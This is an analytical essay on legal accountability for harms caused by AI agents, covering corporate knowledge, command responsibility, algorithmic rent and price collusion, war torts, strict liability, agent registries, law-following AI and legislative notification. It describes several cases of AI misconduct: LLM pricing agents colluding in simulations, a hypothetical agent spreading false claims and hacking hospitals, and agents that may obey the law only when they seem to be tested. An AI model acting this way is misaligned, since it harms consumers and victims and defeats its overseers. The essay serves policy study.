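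### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it what its staff know and intend. In the United States, what an employee learns while doing their job generally counts as the company's knowledge. English law has traditionally been stricter, counting only the state of mind of someone senior enough to represent the company's "controlling mind and will". Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in 2023, so that a company can be guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within their authority.

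Sometimes each employee knows only part of the truth. In the 1980s, banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury to add together what different employees knew, so that if one knew about the withdrawals and another about the reporting rule, the bank knew both. An appeal court upheld the bank's conviction in 1987. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of employees' knowledge that were innocent on their own.

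Adding up employees' knowledge doesn't show that a firm knew something if only its software has the information. Suppose the sales agent in the rival example downloads a report showing that the rival's product passed a safety test, saves a summary in its files, and then posts that the product failed. No employee has read the summary, so under the usual rules the firm may not count as knowing that the product passed, even though it possesses the information.

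*The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes treating a company's algorithms as part of its mind. The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up whenever he wants to go. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. If a company uses an algorithm for thinking that its employees used to do, the law could likewise treat the algorithm's information and decisions as the company's own.

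This approach would treat the firm as knowing that its agent's claim about the safety test was false, just as if a salesman had read the report. The firm would also gain less from not reading reports, because the agent's files would count as the firm's knowledge whether or not anyone opened them.

It is hard to decide how much of a company's data should count as its knowledge. Otto trusts his notebook and consults it constantly, while a company may store millions of documents that no person or software ever uses. The sales agent's summary fairly clearly counts if the agent retrieved it before writing the post. If the summary sat unused in an archive, counting it would punish the firm for storing a lot of data. The proposal also fits companies better than individuals, since it may be fair to fine a firm over information its software held, but a manager should not go to prison for it.

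Krook discusses a related Australian idea called "systems intentionality", under which a company's policies and ways of working reveal its state of mind. A company that develops agents with no process for testing them might be reckless, even if no single employee was. This avoids having to find one guilty person among thousands of employees, though Krook accepts that applying the idea to AI would require changes to the law.

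Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would look for culpability in the design of the AI system. They propose that courts examine three of its observable features:

- How it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent.
- How it makes predictions, as a proxy for foresight.
- What safety measures it has, as a proxy for the standard of care.

One proposal is to draw a graph of how the developer, the company that adapted the model, the business that deployed it, the user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm. Its proponents want to trace blame to people and companies, and they do not want AI to become a legal person.

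In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the copying, and the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang argue that existing copyright rules could leave nobody liable. Their method would direct attention to whoever built the agent to gather as much material as possible, or left out a copyright check.

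They also want to keep blame from falling on whichever person was nearest. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company over its autonomous system. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The method seems most useful for showing carelessness, since a missing safeguard is often direct evidence of it. Inferring intent from design is riskier. Every sales agent tries to make sales, so that goal doesn't show that anyone wanted it to lie. It would be much stronger evidence if a developer had tested honest and dishonest versions and chosen the dishonest one because it sold more. But a prosecutor could use that evidence without the new method, because it concerns what people did with the design.

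### What a commander must have known

Military law can punish commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even crimes the commanders never ordered. Courts have set different standards for what a commander must have known.

The Yugoslavia tribunal tried Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. In 2004 its appeal judges rejected the trial court's view that it was enough if he should have known about the crimes. As Malik and colleagues explain, they required that information actually available to the commander put him on notice of offences. Awareness of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough.

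Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is broader. A military commander can be responsible if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior can be responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

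Malik and colleagues doubt that a commander who merely knows what an autonomous system can do would meet the Blaškić standard. An agent may also finish an attack before any warning reaches the commander, but test results can warn the commander in advance. A commander who had read that an agent attacked simulated hospitals in most trials would have specific information about a serious risk. The Blaškić standard would give some protection to a commander who never ordered trials, but a prosecutor using Article 28 could argue that a responsible commander would have ordered them.

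A more basic obstacle is that Article 28 concerns crimes by the commander's forces, and an AI agent can't commit a crime. If the officer who launched it also lacked criminal intent, the commander may have no subordinate's crime to answer for. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness by the officer might not be enough. In the hospital example, the head of S's intelligence service might also be a civilian superior, and would then benefit from the stricter standard. The contractor would be a subordinate only if the service had effective authority over it.

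### Wilful blindness in the two examples

To prove wilful blindness in the rival example, a prosecutor or the rival would need to show that a manager thought the agent was very probably making false claims and deliberately avoided checking. It would not be enough that the firm asked for no reports. If a colleague had warned the manager that the agent was "making things up about the competition", and the manager had responded by switching off its weekly summaries, that would be strong evidence of both the belief and the avoidance.

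The rival may not need to rely on wilful blindness in a trade libel claim, because reckless disregard for the truth is enough. The doctrine matters more for an offence that requires actual knowledge.

In the hospital example, an officer of S who paid the contractor to break into V's networks intended unauthorised access, so the officer can be guilty of conspiring to hack without having known about the hospital. Wilful blindness matters if the charge requires knowledge that a hospital was the target. The officer's general suspicion that the methods would be ugly is probably too vague to count, because the doctrine requires a belief in that particular fact.

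Wilful blindness also depends on timing. The driver in the earlier example avoids learning about drugs that are already in the parcel. When the contractor launches the agent, there is only a risk of a hospital attack, and a person who ignores that risk is better described as reckless. If the attack has begun when the contractor calls on Tuesday to say that there is "a problem with a hospital", and the officer hangs up before hearing more, the officer is much closer to wilful blindness because there is now an attack to avoid learning about.

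S's own responsibility is a separate question. If the judges accepted deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, it might help V show that S knew about an attack and failed to stop it, but it wouldn't make the attack S's own act.

### Who agreed to a high price

Some wrongs require an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who agree to raise prices break this law, but a petrol station that watches the station across the road and matches its prices usually doesn't, even if both end up charging more.

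Software can blur this distinction. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend prices to all of them. Landlords in such an arrangement need never speak to one another. The plaintiffs argue that each landlord shared its data and followed the recommendations on the understanding that the others were doing the same.

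A federal judge in Tennessee let tenants pursue a similar claim in December 2023. He found it most persuasive that each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would require the same from competing landlords. In 2025, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle with the tenants, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest American apartment manager.

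RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least a year old. No court decided whether the landlords had agreed to anything.

Using the same software is not enough by itself. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that used the same company's pricing software, but could not show that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data or that the hotels had to accept its recommendations. A federal appeals court ruled against the guests in August 2025.

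AI agents may keep prices high even without a common supplier of data. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers in a simulated market. In each round, each model received the past prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. They instructed each model to maximise its seller's long-term profit. Nobody told the models to cooperate, and they could not message each other.

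The models nevertheless settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were considerably higher when the instructions included a reminder not to undermine profitability than when they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The plans the models wrote after the profitability reminder also showed more concern about starting a price war. Neither reminder mentioned collusion, and a manager could easily write either without thinking about competition law.

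A simulated market with two sellers is much simpler than most real ones, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But a March 2026 paper from a forum of British regulators also reports that AI agents have fixed prices and colluded with one another in simulations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

If two real sellers obtained this result, it would be hard to identify an agreement between them. Each seller would have told its own agent to earn a profit, which is lawful. The agents would have reacted to each other's prices, but they can't form a conspiracy. Diamantis's approach might let a court treat each agent's strategy as its company's own. The two companies would then have deliberately matched each other's prices, which is lawful without an agreement. Wilful blindness wouldn't establish an agreement either, because a manager who suspects that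 the agent has stopped competing on price and refuses to check has not thereby agreed to anything with the other seller.

Recent state laws deal with part of this problem. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 applies to software that collects rental data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with such software can break the law even if they never communicate with one another. It thus treats shared use of the software much as older law treats an agreement, but it covers only housing.

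California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates the use of any "common pricing algorithm" in all industries, meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. Plaintiffs can also bring a case to trial more easily, because their complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

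A plaintiff in California must still eventually prove an agreement or coercion. If two shops used separate agents that learned to avoid a price war by watching each other's public prices, the shops would probably have broken neither state's law.

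## Rules that work without proof of who gave the order

New York's law on rental software can apply to landlords without proof of an agreement between them. For deniable AI agents, legislators could similarly attach consequences to facts that are easier to prove than an order, such as who launched an agent or who paid for it. They could also make agents easier to trace, or require developers to build agents that refuse to commit crimes.

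### War torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, imagines a torpedo-armed autonomous patrol system sinking a cruise ship. War crimes require someone to act "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly, so if nobody did, nobody is guilty. Crootof thinks such weapons are too useful to criminalise and proposes a civil remedy instead. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which the state is responsible, even if no individual committed a crime. Crootof argues for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The model is the tort law that courts developed after the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many strangers.

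A later article also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the idea to civilians unintentionally harmed in lawful attacks, to whom states currently owe nothing. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) adds that civilians often go without compensation even when the attack was unlawful.

In *Frameworks for Accountability*, Abraham argues that a state should owe reparations only if it broke the law of war, and that the wider proposal blurs the difference between permissible harms and wrongs. In *Avoid or compensate*, Ronen expects a nearly strict rule to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. Neither objection applies strongly to Crootof's 2016 version, because it covers only serious violations.

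War torts would help V if the two countries were at war and S's own intelligence service ran the agent, because V would not have to show that any officer meant to hit a hospital. They would help much less if S used a contractor, because even under strict liability V would have to connect the contractor's act to S, which is the main difficulty. A treaty could make states liable for any agent they pay for, but the states that rely most on proxies would have little reason to sign.

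### Strict liability and insurance for firms

A legislature could make any firm that deploys an AI agent strictly liable for the harm it does to outsiders, and require the firm to carry insurance, as most countries do for cars. The firm in the rival example would then pay for its agent's false claims even if nobody there had read its reports, which would give the firm a reason to start reading them. The law would have to cover lost sales explicitly, because strict liability often extends only to injury and property damage.

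*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict liability will discourage firms from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. A cap on liability would help. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the fund's value limited what the owner could lose. A modern firm could similarly put money in escrow for each agent, or insure it. But a firm that sets aside $10,000 for an agent capable of doing $1 million of damage leaves its victims with most of the loss, so the minimum escrow or insurance should depend on what the agent is able to do.

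Insurance can pay victims when nobody finds the culprit. In Britain, a body funded by motor insurers compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay an injured patient in V without anyone identifying S or the contractor. But honest operators' premiums would cover the harm caused by hidden ones, while S would pay nothing.

Insurance exclusions may also make attribution matter again. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. If compulsory policies had the same exclusion, the insurer would have a reason to prove that S was behind the attack, because it could then refuse to pay the patient's claim.

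Leibo and colleagues also consider agents with no identifiable owner. They doubt that requiring a named human sponsor for every agent would be enough, because owners die or hide behind shell companies. Their alternative comes from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. But a ship is valuable and hard to replace, while an agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials, so seizure would deter an owner only if the agent had to deposit money before it could do business. The agent in the hospital example could avoid the deposit by renting its servers from a company that doesn't ask for one.

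### Presumptions against the deployer

A presumption is a claim that a court treats as true until someone disproves it. Lawmakers could require courts to presume that whoever deployed an agent, or profited from what it did, is responsible for the harm unless they produce records showing otherwise.

The International Court of Justice did something comparable in 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in a war there. Abraham explains that the Court departed from the usual burden of proof and placed most of it on Uganda for the territory Uganda had occupied. Congo needed to prove only that injuries there had happened. The Court also said more generally that the burden may shift to whichever side is better placed to establish a fact. Abraham finds this flexibility too vague, and several judges had reservations about its consistency.

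An occupying army controls the place where the evidence is. An operator similarly controls the agent's instructions and settings, so it is reasonable to expect the operator to produce them. The analogy doesn't extend to someone who merely profited. A third company that wanted to damage the firm in the rival example could run its own agent to spread lies about the rival and praise the firm. The firm would appear to have profited and would have to prove that the agent wasn't its own, but it couldn't produce the records of an agent it had never run.

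A state could frame S in the same way, by attacking V's hospitals at a time that suited S. Attackers already use false identities, other people's infrastructure and false-flag operations (Tang and Saadé, 2026, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*). A presumption based on profit would make these tricks more rewarding.

A narrower presumption would avoid most of this danger. The court would presume that the harm was within a party's instructions only after the victim had proved, with ordinary evidence, that the party deployed the agent or paid for the job. Someone could still frame an innocent firm by stealing its account, but the firm could defend itself with login records from the model provider.

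In the hospital example, V can already show that S paid the contractor. Under this rule, S would have to produce the contract and its messages, and if it refused, a court could assume that the attack was part of the job. A principal that had arranged never to receive reports would have little to offer in its defence.

S could, however, try to get around the rule by signing a contract for "documents from the ministry only" and giving the real order aloud. Judges would need to compare S's papers with records it couldn't easily forge, such as bank transfers and the contractor's instructions to the agent. They would also need jurisdiction over S, which a presumption can't provide. The rule would be easier to apply to firms, though a small business that had done nothing wrong might lose a case because it kept poor records. Software that keeps the necessary records by default would reduce that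 risk.

### Identifiers and delegated authority

A number plate helps the police find a car's owner after an accident. Several groups of researchers want something similar for AI agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems, outside the agents, that would link an agent's actions to a user or company, help people report incidents and, where possible, reverse harmful actions.

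In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues work out one part of this by extending the standards behind "log in with" buttons. One digital token would identify the user, a second would identify the agent, and a third would record what the user had authorised the agent to do. A website that received all three could check whether the agent had permission to pay a bill, for example.

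Tang and Saadé explain that, beyond a name, investigators would need records of who authorised the agent, where it ran, how it was configured or changed, which policies applied, and where in a chain of agents something went wrong.

The standards developers use today provide much less. Blycha and colleagues examine the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. Its authorisation system is optional and identifies a consenting user only as an account on a server, so it can't show which person or company is legally responsible, or whether the user had authority to act for an employer. Blycha and colleagues also report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised.

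The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes registration and logging duties only for certain "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring. Providers must enter these systems in an EU database, and organisations that use them must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Blycha and colleagues think most AI agents probably fall outside the registration duty. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that an intelligence service used only for spying.

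### Admitting only registered agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a much broader register. Every agent that does anything consequential would have an entry tied to an identified person or company, with documents stating what the agent may do. The public could look up an agent but not see its owner's name, which the registrar would disclose only under conditions set by law. Before each significant action, software attached to the agent would check those documents and allow the action, block it or refer it to a human.

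Any organisation could encourage registration by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, without waiting for a treaty or a new law. The company Nooriam developed the scheme's protocols, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Supercomputer simulations are under way to measure how much harm the scheme would prevent, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet reported results.

Each entry in the log would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if anyone altered an old entry, the fingerprint in the next one would no longer match. This would reveal changes to the record but not actions that nobody recorded. Catching those would require every action to pass through a checkpoint that records it first, and an operator who runs an agent on its own machines can leave the checkpoint out.

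Blycha and colleagues accept that hostile principals won't register, but they expect refusals to make those principals' agents more expensive to run. The agent in the hospital example broke in, so V would have had no request for admission to refuse. Registration would have mattered earlier, when the contractor rented a model and servers. If those companies had refused unregistered customers, the contractor would have had to identify itself, steal someone's identity or find a less careful supplier.

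A bank could reasonably refuse unregistered agents, or a server company could make extra checks on them. Treating the lack of registration as evidence of guilt would be a mistake, since hobbyists, dissidents and small foreign businesses may have innocent reasons for not registering. The lack of registration also doesn't show which state sent an agent. If investigators trusted registered agents too readily, a stolen registration would be very useful in a false-flag operation. Leibo and colleagues worry about a related abuse, in which poor people sell their digital identities to AI agents.

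Registration would be much more useful against the firm in the rival example. If a forum admitted only registered agents, a court could use the registrations to identify the firm behind the invented names. The agent might still pose as a human customer, so the forum would need some way to tell people and agents apart.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier statement of the idea, describes a system that complies whether or not its human principal wants it to, and that treats laws as applying to it as they apply to a person.

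O'Keefe and colleagues call the opposite an "AI henchman", which O'Keefe described on a Lawfare podcast as a perfectly loyal agent willing to break the law for its principal. Governments are a particular concern, because officials who want something illegal done have usually needed other people to do it, and some of those people refuse. In a Lawfare article, O'Keefe and co-authors propose that developers train agents for high-stakes government work to refuse actions that violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. Such training would restore some of the resistance that disappeared in the die-rolling experiments when models replaced human delegates.

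If the contractor in the hospital example had used such an agent, the agent should have stopped when it reached a network it had no permission to enter, whether S wanted the attack, preferred not to know about it or never imagined it. This is a great advantage over liability rules, which leave a victim to find the right defendant after the damage is done.

But the contractor would choose a different model, or alter an open-weight one until it stopped refusing. The proposal therefore works best when the most capable models are available only from companies that keep control of them. Even then, people can lie to an agent. The operators in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed lied to Claude. An agent could guard against this by requiring a credential from a network's owner before breaking into the network. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues describe could be adapted for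 this.

It is also unclear which laws an agent should follow. S's law may permit its intelligence service to hack foreign networks, so an agent that followed only that law might do so. S would have to add rules of international law to the core set, including the protection of hospitals in war. In the rival example, the agent might know that false advertising is illegal but not realise that a particular claim is false.

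O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents have legal duties without becoming legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical limits. This legal category may be workable, but that doesn't show that training can make an agent obey. An agent might follow the law when it appears to be in a test and break it elsewhere, so developers would also need to monitor it in use.

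### Notifying the legislature

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. It would also confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the system, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could later publish a redacted summary.

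A ministry can easily write a misleading notice, so Malik and colleagues would let the committee hold a closed session to question the technical staff who reviewed the operation. They argue that a false account is hard to keep up through several rounds of questions. This is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today:

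- **United Kingdom:** The Intelligence and Security Committee may examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister are satisfied that the operation is no longer under way.
- **Australia:** The law excludes particular operations from the committee's work, whether they are past, current or planned.
- **France:** The parliamentary delegation may not see current operations or the government's instructions about them.
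- **Germany:** The oversight panel covers the intelligence services but not the army's cyber forces.
- **India:** The defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings.
- **United States:** The intelligence committees receive notice of covert actions, but military cyber operations fall under different rules.

Five of the six oversight bodies can receive secret material, but the laws that give them this access often exclude current operations, because governments accepted oversight on the understanding that legislators wouldn't interfere with work in progress. In Canada, a minister can block the review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues suggest adapting this rule and adding a duty to send the record at the start.

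Section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code requires written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. The proposal omits this rule when it contrasts the 48-hour notice that American law requires for certain sensitive military operations with the quarterly briefings that Congress receives on military cyber operations. The United States is therefore closer to the proposal than that contrast suggests, although notice after an operation is less useful than notice at authorisation.

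If S had such a law, its intelligence service would have to write down the targets and likely side effects, making it harder for anyone to stay ignorant of them on purpose and then claim not to have considered them. But the service might argue that it had only hired a contractor and had not deployed an agent itself, so the duty should cover contractors as well.

A government could also avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it. Malik and colleagues accept this weakness and reply that the duty should begin when someone authorises the deployment. The proposal would still not constrain a government that ignored its own law or had no independent legislature. V would also see at most a redacted summary.

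Just Security recommends that senior officials certify each AI system before companies use it in the American programme that lets private companies hack foreign criminals. Several congressional committees would receive the decision and the reasons for it, even if the officials refused certification. Congress would also learn when an operation exceeded its limits. Companies would keep tamper-proof logs and face stronger penalties for negligence.

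### Sanctions and criminal charges

V can act against the contractor without first proving that S was responsible. Prosecutors can charge the contractor with hacking, and V's government can freeze the contractor's assets or bar it from the country. As Chatham House explains, a person can also be guilty of an international crime without anyone attributing the act to a state. In December 2025 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor published a policy of treating crimes committed by cyber means like any other crime. People who knowingly help can also be liable, potentially including the head of a company that hosts an attacker's servers.

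In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, in Milan at the request of the United States. American prosecutors allege that Xu worked for a Shanghai company and stole COVID-19 research on the instructions of China's Ministry of State Security. The prosecutors could charge him without an international court first finding China responsible. Xu's alleged partner, Zhang Yu, was still at large when the US Justice Department announced the arrest. The charges made foreign travel dangerous for people who do this kind of hacking, but it is much harder to tell whether they led the ministry to use fewer contractors.

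Such measures may also suit S, since the contractor takes the punishment and S keeps its deniability. But the contractor may be the only outsider who knows what S asked for. If V arrests the contractor, it can offer a shorter sentence in return for testimony.

Governments can impose sanctions on weaker evidence than a criminal court would accept, which makes sanctions faster but increases the risk of punishing the wrong people. Allowing appeals to an independent court would reduce that risk, although a government may be unwilling to show the court the intelligence it relied on.

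### Orders, arranged ignorance and accidents

The measures differ in how well they deal with the three situations that can look the same to a victim.

| Measure | Ordered harm | Arranged ignorance | Accident | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War torts | Covered | Covered | Covered | A link to the state, normally in wartime |
| Strict liability for firms | Covered | Covered | Covered | A known deployer |
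| Presumption about instructions | Covered | Covered | The deployer can rebut it with good records | Proof of who deployed the agent or paid |
| Registration and logs | Reveal recorded orders | Reveal settings and missing reports | Help to show what went wrong | An operator that takes part |
| Law-following AI | May prevent it | May prevent it | May prevent it | A model whose training works and stays intact |
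| Legislative notification | Creates a record of approval | Makes officials consider side effects | Shows what officials expected | A government that obeys its own law |
| Sanctions and charges | Reach the contractor | Reach the contractor | Charges are difficult without intent | A known operator |

Strict liability is the simplest answer in the rival example, because the rival can identify the firm and doesn't need to know why the reports were missing. The firm owes the same compensation for an honest accident as for a deliberate smear campaign, but courts can still reserve fines and punitive damages for firms that wanted the harm or chose not to know about it.

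In the hospital example, a presumption about instructions would do the most to overcome S's silence, if V could find a court with power over S. Without one, V's more realistic options are to pursue the contractor and to press model providers to build agents that refuse such work. These steps could make attacks rarer and more expensive, but S might never be held responsible for this attack.

Strict liability also gives a firm more reason to delete its records and hope that nobody traces the agent, because the firm expects to pay for every accident. Lawmakers could counter this by combining strict liability with higher penalties for missing logs and lower ones for firms that report an incident promptly. The reduction would have to be large enough to outweigh the legal risk of reporting, since plaintiffs have already used OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach against the company.
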